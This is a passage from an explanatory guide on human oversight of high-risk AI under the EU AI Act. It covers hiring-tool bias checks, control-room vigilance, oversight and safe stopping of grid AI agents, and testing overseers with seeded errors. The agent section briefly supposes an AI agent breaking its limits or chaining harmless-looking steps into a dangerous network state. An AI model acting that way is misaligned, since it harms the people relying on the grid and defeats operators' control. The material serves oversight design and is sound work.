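The right to see rejected applicants' documents is especially valuable because, with an expert's help, a council could use them to compare selection rates across a year of vacancies without relying on the developers' figures. The council could also make its consent to the selection guidelines conditional on regular reports of these rates.

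A works council is still an imperfect substitute for a customer. It represents employees, so it may care more about internal candidates than about external ones, who cannot vote for its members. Few councils have a statistician, and many small companies have no council. Unions can also negotiate over AI, and *The impact of AI on the European financial sector 2025* (2025) gives Spain's national banking agreement as an example.

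### Recruiters for cases, an analyst for patterns

Recruiters are well placed to judge individual applications because they know what the job involves and can notice when the tool has misread a foreign qualification or counted parental leave as an unexplained gap. They should be able to invite any applicant to interview, however the tool ranked them.

The employer should assign someone with statistical skill who is independent of the developers to look for bias across all applicants. Every month this analyst should compare the selection rates of different groups, first among all applicants and then among those who meet the job's requirements. They should do this for both the tool's ranking and the recruiters' final choices, because either can introduce bias. In a large company this might take a day or two a month.

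A smaller employer with 80 applicants a year can't learn much from selection rates, since a difference of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 17 points. But an employer that built its own tool can test it directly. The analyst can take several hundred old CVs, change only the name or add a year of parental leave, and see whether the ranking changes.

The analyst could also show recruiters the results while they work. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 non-experts who made simulated parole decisions. When participants saw information about the AI's possible ethnic bias, their decisions were less biased than when they worked alone, but only marginally fairer than when they saw balanced AI recommendations without that information. The researchers generated the bias figures at random,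 so it is unclear how well this would work with a real hiring tool.

Recruiters should not correct a gap in selection rates by inviting the next woman on the list regardless of her CV, because this could unlawfully discriminate against the man she displaces. If the gap remains among equally qualified applicants, the analyst should be able to suspend the ranking until the developers find the cause. The recruiters would then have to read the applications unsorted. For any vacancy still open, they would also have to reconsider applicants the tool has already rejected.

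## Whether engineers and operators can oversee technical systems

Control-room staff get much faster feedback than recruiters, because a failed line or generator shows on their screens within seconds. Their oversight is difficult because the automation rarely fails, and when it does, they have to notice, understand what has gone wrong and act, sometimes in less than a minute.

### The engineer who built it and the operator who watches it

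"An engineer oversees the system" can be ambiguous. At the invented grid operator, the engineer could be the developer who built the overload predictor or the person on shift in the control room, and the two may have the same degree and job title.

The developer knows which data she trained the model on and can often guess why an output looks odd. But she would be reviewing her own work, and she is probably off duty when the component makes a strange proposal at night. The control-room engineer has no stake in the model and knows the network, including which lines are out for repair, but he may not know enough about the model to anticipate a fault.

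Suppose the developer knows that the training data end in March, and the control-room engineer knows that a large wind farm opens in May. The predictions for nearby power lines could be wrong from the day the wind farm opens, and neither of them would expect it unless they talked.

Gaube and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which developers monitor a system's technical functions against benchmarks and experts in the field judge its outputs. The control-room engineer should therefore oversee the system and have authority to reject any proposal, while the developer explains and repairs it. The company also needs a routine for combining their knowledge. For example, the control room could send the developers a monthly list of planned network changes, and the developers could reply in writing, identifying those that affect the model.

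### Watching a system that seldom fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why overseeing automation is so hard. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft and drew on other people's experiments.

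According to Bainbridge, even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from the computer is difficult because skills fade without use. After years of only watching, an operator may have become inexperienced again, yet he has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and running it takes more skill than usual. If the company installed the computer because it weighs more factors more quickly than a person can, the operator also can't verify its decisions as they happen. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

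Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to step in. That investment could reduce the savings organisations expect from using automation to cut staff.

The half-hour figure goes back to experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published from 1948. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the research since then. People detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. In Mackworth's experiments, a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. The decline can also start sooner, and *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* gives 15 minutes as typical and 8 minutes under demanding conditions.

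Researchers still disagree about why people monitoring a system miss more signals over time. Watchers may become worse at distinguishing signals from the background, grow reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop looking for a while. Encouraging staff to report doubtful signals would help reluctant watchers but not those who have stopped looking.

These results come almost entirely from laboratories. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the decline but only four of people at their real jobs. In one, radar operators got worse after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft, though the report gave little detail about its methods. In another, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 radar operators. Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is "humanly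 impossible" is therefore too strong for working professionals. A grid operator would still be unwise to have one person watch a quiet screen for a whole shift, since breaks and rotation cost little.

### How long it takes to regain control

Some of the best measurements of takeover come from driving, where researchers can time how long drivers need to take control after an automated car signals them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles. In one collection of 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers need far longer than the average, so a car that allows only the average time will not give them enough.

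These studies measure the time until the driver first deliberately uses the wheel or brake, and leave out the time then needed to avoid the hazard. By comparison, an attentive operator of the Uber car in Tempe would have had two to four seconds before the crash.

Some cars give drivers much less time. In tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who relied on that warning would almost certainly react too late. But drivers may treat very early warnings as false alarms. Liang and colleagues found that results improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse again if the warning comes unnecessarily early.

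Control room operators take longer to step in than drivers do, because they have to understand a whole network before acting. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in at once must act on very little information. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* also describes how supervisors of reliable automation may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* lists slower responses by controllers when automation handles the routine work.

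Automation can help operators, though. Bainbridge cites an aviation study in which manual control was better for a single simple task, but an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit simulator. Computer help seems most useful when the operator is busy.

### Reviewing more code than people can read

Software development offers good evidence on how much people can review, because each change leaves a record of who checked it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

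The study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output per developer roughly doubled. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

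The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues caution that both measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain.

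The result is much weaker evidence about safety components. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. Customers will find a broken button within hours, but a fault in the overload predictor that matters only when two lines fail on a hot day could stay hidden for years. A grid operator also can't undo a blackout the way a software company can usually undo a bad release. And one dangerous fault in 10,000 changes would raise the revert rate by only 0.01 percentage points, even if somebody found it.

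*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice faults that trigger no warning. Thirty-six people each used an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

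Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in a control room, operators' knowledge of the network matters more than their experience with AI.

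A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that managers can't rely on last month's incident to keep control room staff alert.

### When the system is an agent

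An overload predictor gives its overseer one proposal at a time, but an AI agent may carry out dozens of steps in one task, which changes the overseer's job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 61% of the time. If an engineer spends one minute approving each step, the approvals take 50 minutes, and the engineer might have done much of the work in that time.

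Steps can also look harmless one by one. An agent might postpone the repair of one line, reroute power through another and reduce a reserve. An engineer might approve each step, yet together they could leave the network unable to withstand a storm.

AI is only beginning to enter grid control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools there. It offers operators several plans for relieving network congestion, which leaves them a real choice. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes agents that turn an engineer's request into simulations, run them and summarise the results. Its requirements include human oversight, traceable steps and role-based access rights. Simulations are a sensible place to start with agents because an engineer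 who reads beyond the summary can catch a mistake before it affects the network.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14 of the AI Act is poorly suited to AI agents. In their view, Article 14(4) assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. Agents may act too quickly for anyone to follow. An emergency stop triggered by certain events works only if the designers foresaw those events, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. If an agent cuts power to a district, the company can restore the supply but can't undo the hours people spent without it.

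The criticism about reversal is probably too strong. Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to disregard, override *or* reverse an output, so requiring their approval before an irreversible action would arguably be enough. The criticism is harder to answer when overseers can't understand what they are approving, because their approval then means little.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 26 clearly obliges a deployer to set up complex oversight measures that the provider specifies. A grid operator that built its own agent would gain little from this uncertainty, because as the provider it must still make effective oversight possible.

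Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that checking every action defeats the purpose of an agent, and that reviewing patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent starts. A person would set the rules and limits the agent must work within, and specify when it must hand a decision to a human. Afterwards, that person would inspect the logs and revise the rules. They intend this to supplement live intervention, and consider it arguably in line with Article 14.

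Their proposal still depends on people foreseeing what could go wrong, which is the same weakness that Gardhouse and colleagues see in emergency stops. Limits on results avoid part of this problem, although somebody still has to think of all the results that matter. A rule that no line may carry more than its rated load works for any sequence of steps the agent might choose. Bainbridge similarly recommended that computers that check human operators should, in most cases, check the effects of an action, because this makes no assumptions about the person's strategy.

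Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In a control room, the engineers might forget a limit (specification), the developers might code it wrongly (translation), the agent might break it (compliance), or nobody might read the logs (inspection). A separate program that the agent can't change should therefore enforce the limits. Baum and colleagues' argument is philosophical, so it is still unclear how much harm setting limits in advance would prevent.

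### The grid operator's control room

At the invented grid operator, the engineer on shift oversees the overload predictor, and a developer is on call to explain odd outputs. The engineer shouldn't have to watch the predictor continuously. A separate alarm can compare the load on each line with its limit, and the predictor's earlier predictions with what happened. The company should test this alarm regularly, since nobody will notice that it has failed when there is nothing to set it off.

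When the component proposes disconnecting a line, the screen should show the line's current and predicted load, the age of the measurements and the time left to decide. It should also show the effect on neighbouring lines and at least one alternative plan. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so the screen should also show how often the component has intervened in the past few hours. If that number jumps from two to fifteen, something is probably wrong even if every line is within its limit.

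Engineers and operators can have very little time to understand a failure. In the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, generators supplying 2.2 gigawatts disconnected within 20 seconds, according to EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute. The trade site Digital Substation reports that the whole cascade took about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's official account, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. A panel of 49 experts published its final report almost eleven months after the blackout, so an engineer could not be expected to work out the causes in 90 seconds.

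That blackout was mainly a failure of voltage control. An overloaded line usually heats up more slowly, so engineers will often have several minutes to respond. Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a failure develops. The table applies it to the overload predictor, and the exact times are illustrative.

| Time before serious harm | What acts first | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a minute | Automatic protection within fixed limits | Set the limits beforehand and review the event afterwards |
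| One to ten minutes | The engineer on shift, with a response practised on a simulator | Choose between prepared plans |
| More than ten minutes | The engineer on shift | Check the proposal independently and call the developer if it looks odd |

Bainbridge argued that failures that take only seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, the company should not build the system, and adding an approval button for the engineer would not make it safe.

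### Stopping safely

A factory can often achieve the safe halt that Article 14(4)(e) requires by stopping its machines and waiting. A power grid is more like an aircraft in flight, an example Bainbridge gives of a system that people must stabilise rather than shut down. Digital Substation reports that restoring power after the Iberian blackout took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners on AI in systems that control physical equipment. It emphasises human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. The grid operator has to decide what a failsafe would be for its own component.

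Pressing stop should halt the AI component but leave the grid running. Fixed rules that the engineers have already tested would take over, and the conventional devices that disconnect a line when its current gets too high would keep working. The company could also lower the permitted load on each line while the component is off, to give the engineers more time to respond to a problem.

An agent is harder to stop because it may be halfway through a task. Suppose it relieves an overloaded power line by cutting generation in the north by 200 megawatts, then raising it by the same amount in the south. If an engineer stops it between the two changes, the grid is 200 megawatts short until reserves fill the gap. The designers should therefore treat the two changes as one step. After a normal stop command, the agent completes or reverses that step, then halts. The engineer also needs an immediate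 stop, in case the step itself is a mistake, and a practised way to restore the balance by hand.

The developers should simulate a stop at every point in the agent's task and check whether the network could then survive the loss of any one line. If it could not, the agent should need approval before reaching that point. The engineers also have to remain able to work without the component. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't feasible.

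Running the grid with lower limits costs money, because the company may have to pay some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. Managers should accept this cost in writing before launch. An engineer who expects to be held responsible for it may wait too long to stop the system.

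## Testing whether oversight works

An organisation can test whether its overseers notice the system's errors by having a tester plant known errors, called seeded errors, among correct outputs and count how many the overseers correct. This takes staff time and a little statistics, but it gives much stronger evidence than approval logs or override rates.

### What records can't show

A reviewer's signature doesn't prove that the review worked. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested people who review the work of the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI tool for planning radiotherapy that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is developing. One radiation therapist pointed out every planted error in a set of CT scans, then got distracted and approved all the scans. The approval log would have looked the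 same if the therapist had never opened the images. The therapist also reported the highest possible confidence.

More detailed logs help somewhat. A discussion on a European Commission forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, suggests recording what the clinician saw, which model version was running and whether they could still intervene. Such a log shows that the clinician had a fair chance to catch an error, but not whether they would have caught it.

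Override rates are just as hard to interpret. The three reviewers in this table all change 2% of outputs:

| Reviewer | Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False override rate | Share of outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with a good system | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Inattentive, with a poor system | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Changes outputs at random | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

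A high override rate is also weak evidence that oversight works, since the HR and banking staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often disagreed with a biased model and still let it influence whom they chose. But a sudden change in the rate is a good reason to investigate.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. This is quick, but a workplace can pass even if its overseers miss most errors. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while testers record which errors the overseers detect and correct. This costs more and requires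 people who know how to run such studies, and the result may not apply to another workplace.

Some requirements are also hard to test because people disagree on the right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation writes its justification afterwards.

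They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when the checklist gives an unclear result. For a high-risk system, it seems safer to test even when the checklist result is clear. The distracted therapist had watched a training video and could have rejected any scan, so a checklist would probably have shown no problem. The checklist is still worth completing first, because if it shows that nurses have no override button, there is no point in testing them.

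### Running a test with seeded errors

The invented hospital could test the oversight of its sepsis alert in these steps:

1. Choose the errors that matter. Nealon and colleagues selected errors that had happened before, could affect treatment and were possible to simulate. The hospital should include low scores for patients whose blood results are missing.
2. Establish the right answers first. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, has the tester work out the answer independently, keep a verified copy and then introduce one known error.
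3. Put the errors into a copy of the system, among last year's cases with the names removed. No patient's care then depends on the nurse's answer.
4. Set the pass mark before anyone takes part.
5. Ask the nurses who normally oversee the alert to review the cases, with their usual screen and the usual time per patient.
6. Calculate the catch rate and the false override rate, and time each case. If a nurse notices an error but makes the wrong correction, count it as a miss.
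7. Repeat the test with new cases, after telling the nurses to look for errors.

The last step, which also comes from *Known Good, Known Bad*, helps explain a poor result. If the nurses do much better once they are looking for errors, they can recognise them but don't normally check closely enough. If they do no better, they may lack the knowledge or the information. The protocol comes from work on organic chemistry, and using it in patient care would require validating it with clinical cases.

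Published catch rates are a poor substitute for the hospital's own test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. In the studies that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected, automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. The hospital's nurses may therefore do better than the published rates, but they could also do worse on a busy night.

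The employer should seed only clear mistakes, such as a low rank for an applicant whose foreign degree the tool has misread. Bias across many applicants needs a different test. A tester could alter a copy of one month's rankings so that fewer women reach the shortlist, then check whether the analyst notes the drop in the monthly report. The grid operator can run its test on a simulator and count a bad proposal as missed if it is rejected only after the line has failed.

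The organisation should repeat the test after each update, because a new model may make different errors. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to retest and mention staff changes as another possible trigger. People's habits can also change without an update. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A yearly test would be a reasonable minimum.

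### Spain's forced-error mode

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends something similar in its guide to human oversight. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before launch and in training, and analyses how people respond. The mode should work only in a test environment, because in live use it could cause a real error.

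In one of the guide's examples, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, an official has to correct an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. AESIA also asks for special attention to training and evaluation when there is a new version of the data or the model.

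The guide is the most concrete official advice on the subject, but it is not binding and lets the organisation choose the number of errors and the pass mark. An organisation that both builds and uses its AI can follow the guide fairly cheaply, because its own developers can build the mode.

### Physicists who checked radiotherapy plans

A test at MD Anderson shows why the false override rate matters as much as the catch rate. In a newer prototype of the planning tool, clinic staff enter the radiation dose and the safety margin around the treatment target, and the software produces the plan. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) gave five physicists 20 of these plans, five of which contained a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both.

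The physicists caught most of the wrong doses and never flagged a correct one, but they did much worse on margins. Two missed all four wrong margins. The other three caught all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. A test that measured only the catch rate would have given these three a perfect score. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, then by the formula for when review reduces errors, even the best of the three would do more good than harm only if more than about 27% of plans had a wrong margin.

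The seeded errors imitated human data-entry mistakes, not AI mistakes, but the finding probably applies to both because the main difficulty was measuring a small three-dimensional margin by hand. Experience ranged from three months to ten years and made no visible difference to who caught the errors.

### How many errors to seed

Suppose the hospital's nurses catch all 30 seeded errors. Their true miss rate could still be about 10%, because nurses who miss one error in ten would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate *p* that is compatible with *n* seeded errors and no misses is given by

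(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest tests. If the nurses miss one error, the hospital needs 93 seeded errors instead of 59 to show that the miss rate is no higher than 5%.

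The formula assumes that each error is a separate trial with the same chance of a miss, which is doubtful when the same person reviews several errors. The five physicists together caught 12 of 20 wrong margins, or 60%, but each of them caught either all of their errors or none. The hospital should therefore look at each nurse's results as well as the average. With 30 errors divided among ten nurses, each sees only three, which is too few to show that any one nurse is reliable. Similarly, if the 30 errors are split evenly into five kinds, catching all six of one kind is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 39% for that kind.

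### Staff who expect a test

People who expect planted errors look harder for them. In the study by Court and colleagues, one physicist who had never flagged a margin began to do so once the subject had come up. Nealon and colleagues avoided this by telling participants that the study was about the tool's usability. An employer can't use that explanation every year, but it could hold regular practice sessions, some without planted errors, and tell staff and the works council in general terms what the sessions are for.

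Nurses may also realise they are being tested if errors are too frequent. A test with 30 errors in 300 cases has an error rate of 10%, while the real alert might be wrong in only 2% of cases. Including 30 errors at that rate would take 1,500 cases, or 50 hours of review at two minutes each. Most hospitals will have to accept the higher error rate and treat the measured catch rate as an overestimate. A failed test is therefore usually stronger evidence than a passed one, unless the nurses took less care because no real patient was involved.

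The pass mark should be based on the system's real error rate. Suppose the nurses correct 24 of the 30 errors and wrongly change 14 of the 270 correct outputs. In the test, they reduce errors from 30 to 20. On the ward, with the alert wrong in 2% of cases, the same nurses would increase errors from 20 to about 55 per 1,000 patients. This may be acceptable if nearly all the wrong changes just move somebody up the queue, but the hospital should decide that before the test.

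### What to change after a failed test

If the system is already in use, the hospital first needs a temporary safeguard, such as a second reader or a switch back to the ordinary queue. It can then try the following remedies in order and retest after each one.

**The interface** comes first because a change to it affects every overseer on every shift. In Nealon and colleagues' study, four trainee radiation oncologists caught six of eight errors in treatment orders. They said the condensed list made mistakes easy to overlook. After the team separated the entries for the left and right sides of the body, five new trainees caught all ten errors. With such small numbers, the improvement could be luck, but using new people was sensible because the first four already knew the errors.

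Some changes to the screen don't help. Court and colleagues put "NonStandardMargin" in the labels of some plans, and the physicists still did no better. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task. Having overseers judge the case first, as a second reader does, also reduces over-reliance. The best change may be one that prevents the error. Court's team is adding default margins to its tool, and a warning when somebody changes them.

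**Workload** is the next thing to check, especially if the nurses did well when told to look for errors. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which doctors reviewing one another's treatment plans missed 45% of simulated errors. The time they spent on each plan and when they reviewed it in the session seemed to affect how many errors they caught. A hospital could therefore try shorter sessions and fewer cases per nurse. A checklist may also help reviewers use their time well. *Development and validation of a checklist*, a paper on automatically generated radiotherapy plans, cites earlier studies in which checklists improved error detection.

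**Training** comes third. It suits errors that overseers don't recognise even when they are looking for them and have enough time.

**Narrowing the use** means removing the cases that people can't oversee. For example, the hospital could switch off the score for patients without blood results. It could also give part of the review to somebody else. None of the physicists in Nealon and colleagues' final round noticed that parts of a tumour outline were missing. They regarded the step as a formality and didn't feel entitled to question doctors' work. The team stopped counting the step as a check and left that check to the radiation oncologists.

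**Withdrawing the system** is the last resort if overseers still miss too many dangerous errors. The hospital can't let the alert run without review, because Article 14 requires effective oversight of every high-risk system.

### Whether training reduces over-reliance

There is little direct evidence that training helps overseers catch more AI errors. In one study, physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course still reasoned worse when a language model gave them bad advice. In Nealon and colleagues' study, participants watched a training video just before the test, and several missed errors while reporting high confidence. Neither study compared trained people with untrained ones, so training may have helped without solving the problem.

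*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model after AI literacy training. But doctors could benefit more just by accepting more good advice, even if they got no better at rejecting bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance only as a potential remedy for automation bias.

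Court and colleagues point out that training reaches only those who attend, and that people forget the details. They consider modifying the device or its interface generally more effective. Sterz and colleagues and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* both recommend training overseers on known errors. This seems more promising than a lecture about bias, because overseers practise the task and learn immediately what they missed.

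A hospital can measure the effect of training by training a randomly chosen half of its nurses and testing everyone before it trains the rest. The test would need to be fairly large, because with 30 seeded errors in each half, a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80% would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. Several hospitals with similar alerts could pool their results. Each round of training and testing needs new cases, or the nurses may remember the answers.

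### Who should run the test

When an organisation has built its own system, the developers and the head of the department both have a reason to influence the test, because the developers would like to blame a failure on the nurses and the department head would like to blame the screen. The hospital's patient safety office or its independent validators should therefore keep the list of seeded errors, score the answers and report to both owners. The developers supply the forced-error mode, and clinicians who aren't taking part choose the errors.

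The MD Anderson teams tested their own tool and published poor results, so developers can run such tests honestly. Their work also shows why an outsider is useful. After one physicist had finished, Nealon and colleagues removed a type of error from the test because checking for it wasn't the physicists' job. That was a fair reason, but a team under pressure could find an equally plausible reason to remove any error that people keep missing. Somebody outside the project should approve and record such changes.

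A small organisation with nobody who can design the test could ask a university psychology department for help, or exchange testers with a similar organisation. Managers shouldn't use the results to discipline individuals, because overseers who fear punishment may start to override any output that looks slightly odd.

### The European standard on oversight

The European standard that should eventually guide such tests is still a draft, and its number has changed. AESIA's guide and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, both refer to prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft). But the version of prEN 18229-1 that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only which events to log and how to protect the logs. The events include those that point to a substantial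 modification or help the deployer monitor the system.

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 now covers human oversight. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. The table of contents lists clauses on overload, reaction times, the review of oversight assignments and testing for automation bias. The testing clause is less than a page long, so it probably won't specify how many errors to seed or what catch rate is good enough.

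The final text may stay close to the draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure under which an AI standard that receives a positive response can skip the formal vote, and comments are left for the next version. An organisation could therefore reasonably plan its tests around the draft now, but following the draft does not yet create a legal presumption of compliance with Article 14.

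## Deciding whether to appoint an AI risk manager

An organisation that tests its oversight every year also needs someone to make sure the tests happen and developers fix any faults found. A large hospital may want to create a post for this work. The AI Act doesn't require one, and hardly anyone has measured whether such posts prevent harm, so the decision depends mostly on how much work there is and who else could do it.

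### What the law requires

In Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, providers and deployers have no duty to appoint an AI officer. Article 17 does require the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for complying with the Act. These must cover twelve areas listed in Article 17(1), including testing, data management and incident reporting. Point (m) also requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for every area on the list.

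The simplest framework is a table with a job title next to each of the twelve items. A job title is better than a department, since everyone in a department can assume a colleague is handling the item. Article 17 covers only the provider's duties, so an organisation with both roles should add its deployer duties, such as choosing overseers, to the same table.

The table should also name who may stop the system. Articles 20 and 26(5) place the duties to disable or suspend a system on the organisation as a whole. If the framework names nobody, the head of data science and the senior emergency physician may each wait for the other to act.

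Under Article 17(2), the quality management system should be proportionate to the provider's size, but a small provider must still achieve the same level of protection. A small firm can therefore write shorter documentation than a hospital, as long as it assigns every task to someone.

### How the job differs from the overseer's

An AI risk manager's main job is to identify, assess and follow up the risks of all the organisation's AI systems.

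| | Overseer | AI risk manager |
|---|---|---|
| What they look at | One output or one shift | Every AI system, over months or years |
| Typical action | Moves a patient up the queue | Notices that one fault caused nine such moves and makes sure the developers repair it |
| Time to act | Seconds to hours | Days to months |
| What they must know | The patients, the job or the network | How models fail, what the law requires and whom to ask about the rest |
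| Does the AI Act require them? | Yes, under Article 26(2) | No |

If the hospital appoints a risk manager, it still has to choose overseers, because someone who works in an office on weekdays can't review the emergency queue at three in the morning. The risk manager can follow up a software repair for six weeks, which a nurse with thirty patients doesn't have time to do.

Much of an AI risk manager's job is follow-up. Validators test the model, analysts compare groups and the patient safety office classifies incidents. The risk manager keeps one list of the known risks, makes sure that each has an owner and a deadline, and goes to the chief executive when an owner misses a deadline. The decision to accept a risk should stay with the managers who build and use the system, because a risk manager who made that decision would later have to review it.

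### Posts that other rules require

Lawmakers have created posts similar to an AI risk manager for medical devices, personal data, health software and government AI. An organisation that writes its own job description for the role can borrow from all of them.

| Post | Qualifications | Independence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person responsible for regulatory compliance (EU medical devices) | A relevant degree and one year's experience in device regulation or quality management, or four years' experience | No general ban on other duties | The manufacturer may not disadvantage them for doing the job properly |
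| Data protection officer (EU) | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | Takes no instructions on the job, reports to top management and has no conflicting duties | The organisation may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job |
| Clinical safety officer (NHS in England) | A registered clinician who knows risk management | No general rule that separates them from the project | None specific to the post |
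| Chief AI officer (US federal agencies) | Expertise in AI | Senior, but also has to promote the use of AI | None specific to the post |

**The device compliance post** comes from Article 15 of the Medical Devices Regulation. Its holder makes sure that the manufacturer checks devices before release, keeps the technical documentation up to date, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents. Manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees and a small turnover may instead use an outside expert who is permanently available to them. A manufacturer with 60 employees does not qualify for this exception.

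The in-house exemption for hospitals extends to Article 15, so a hospital that builds the hypothetical sepsis alert under the exemption does not need the compliance person that a company selling it would need. The hospital has more reason than the company to create a post voluntarily, because it also has no customer to check its work.

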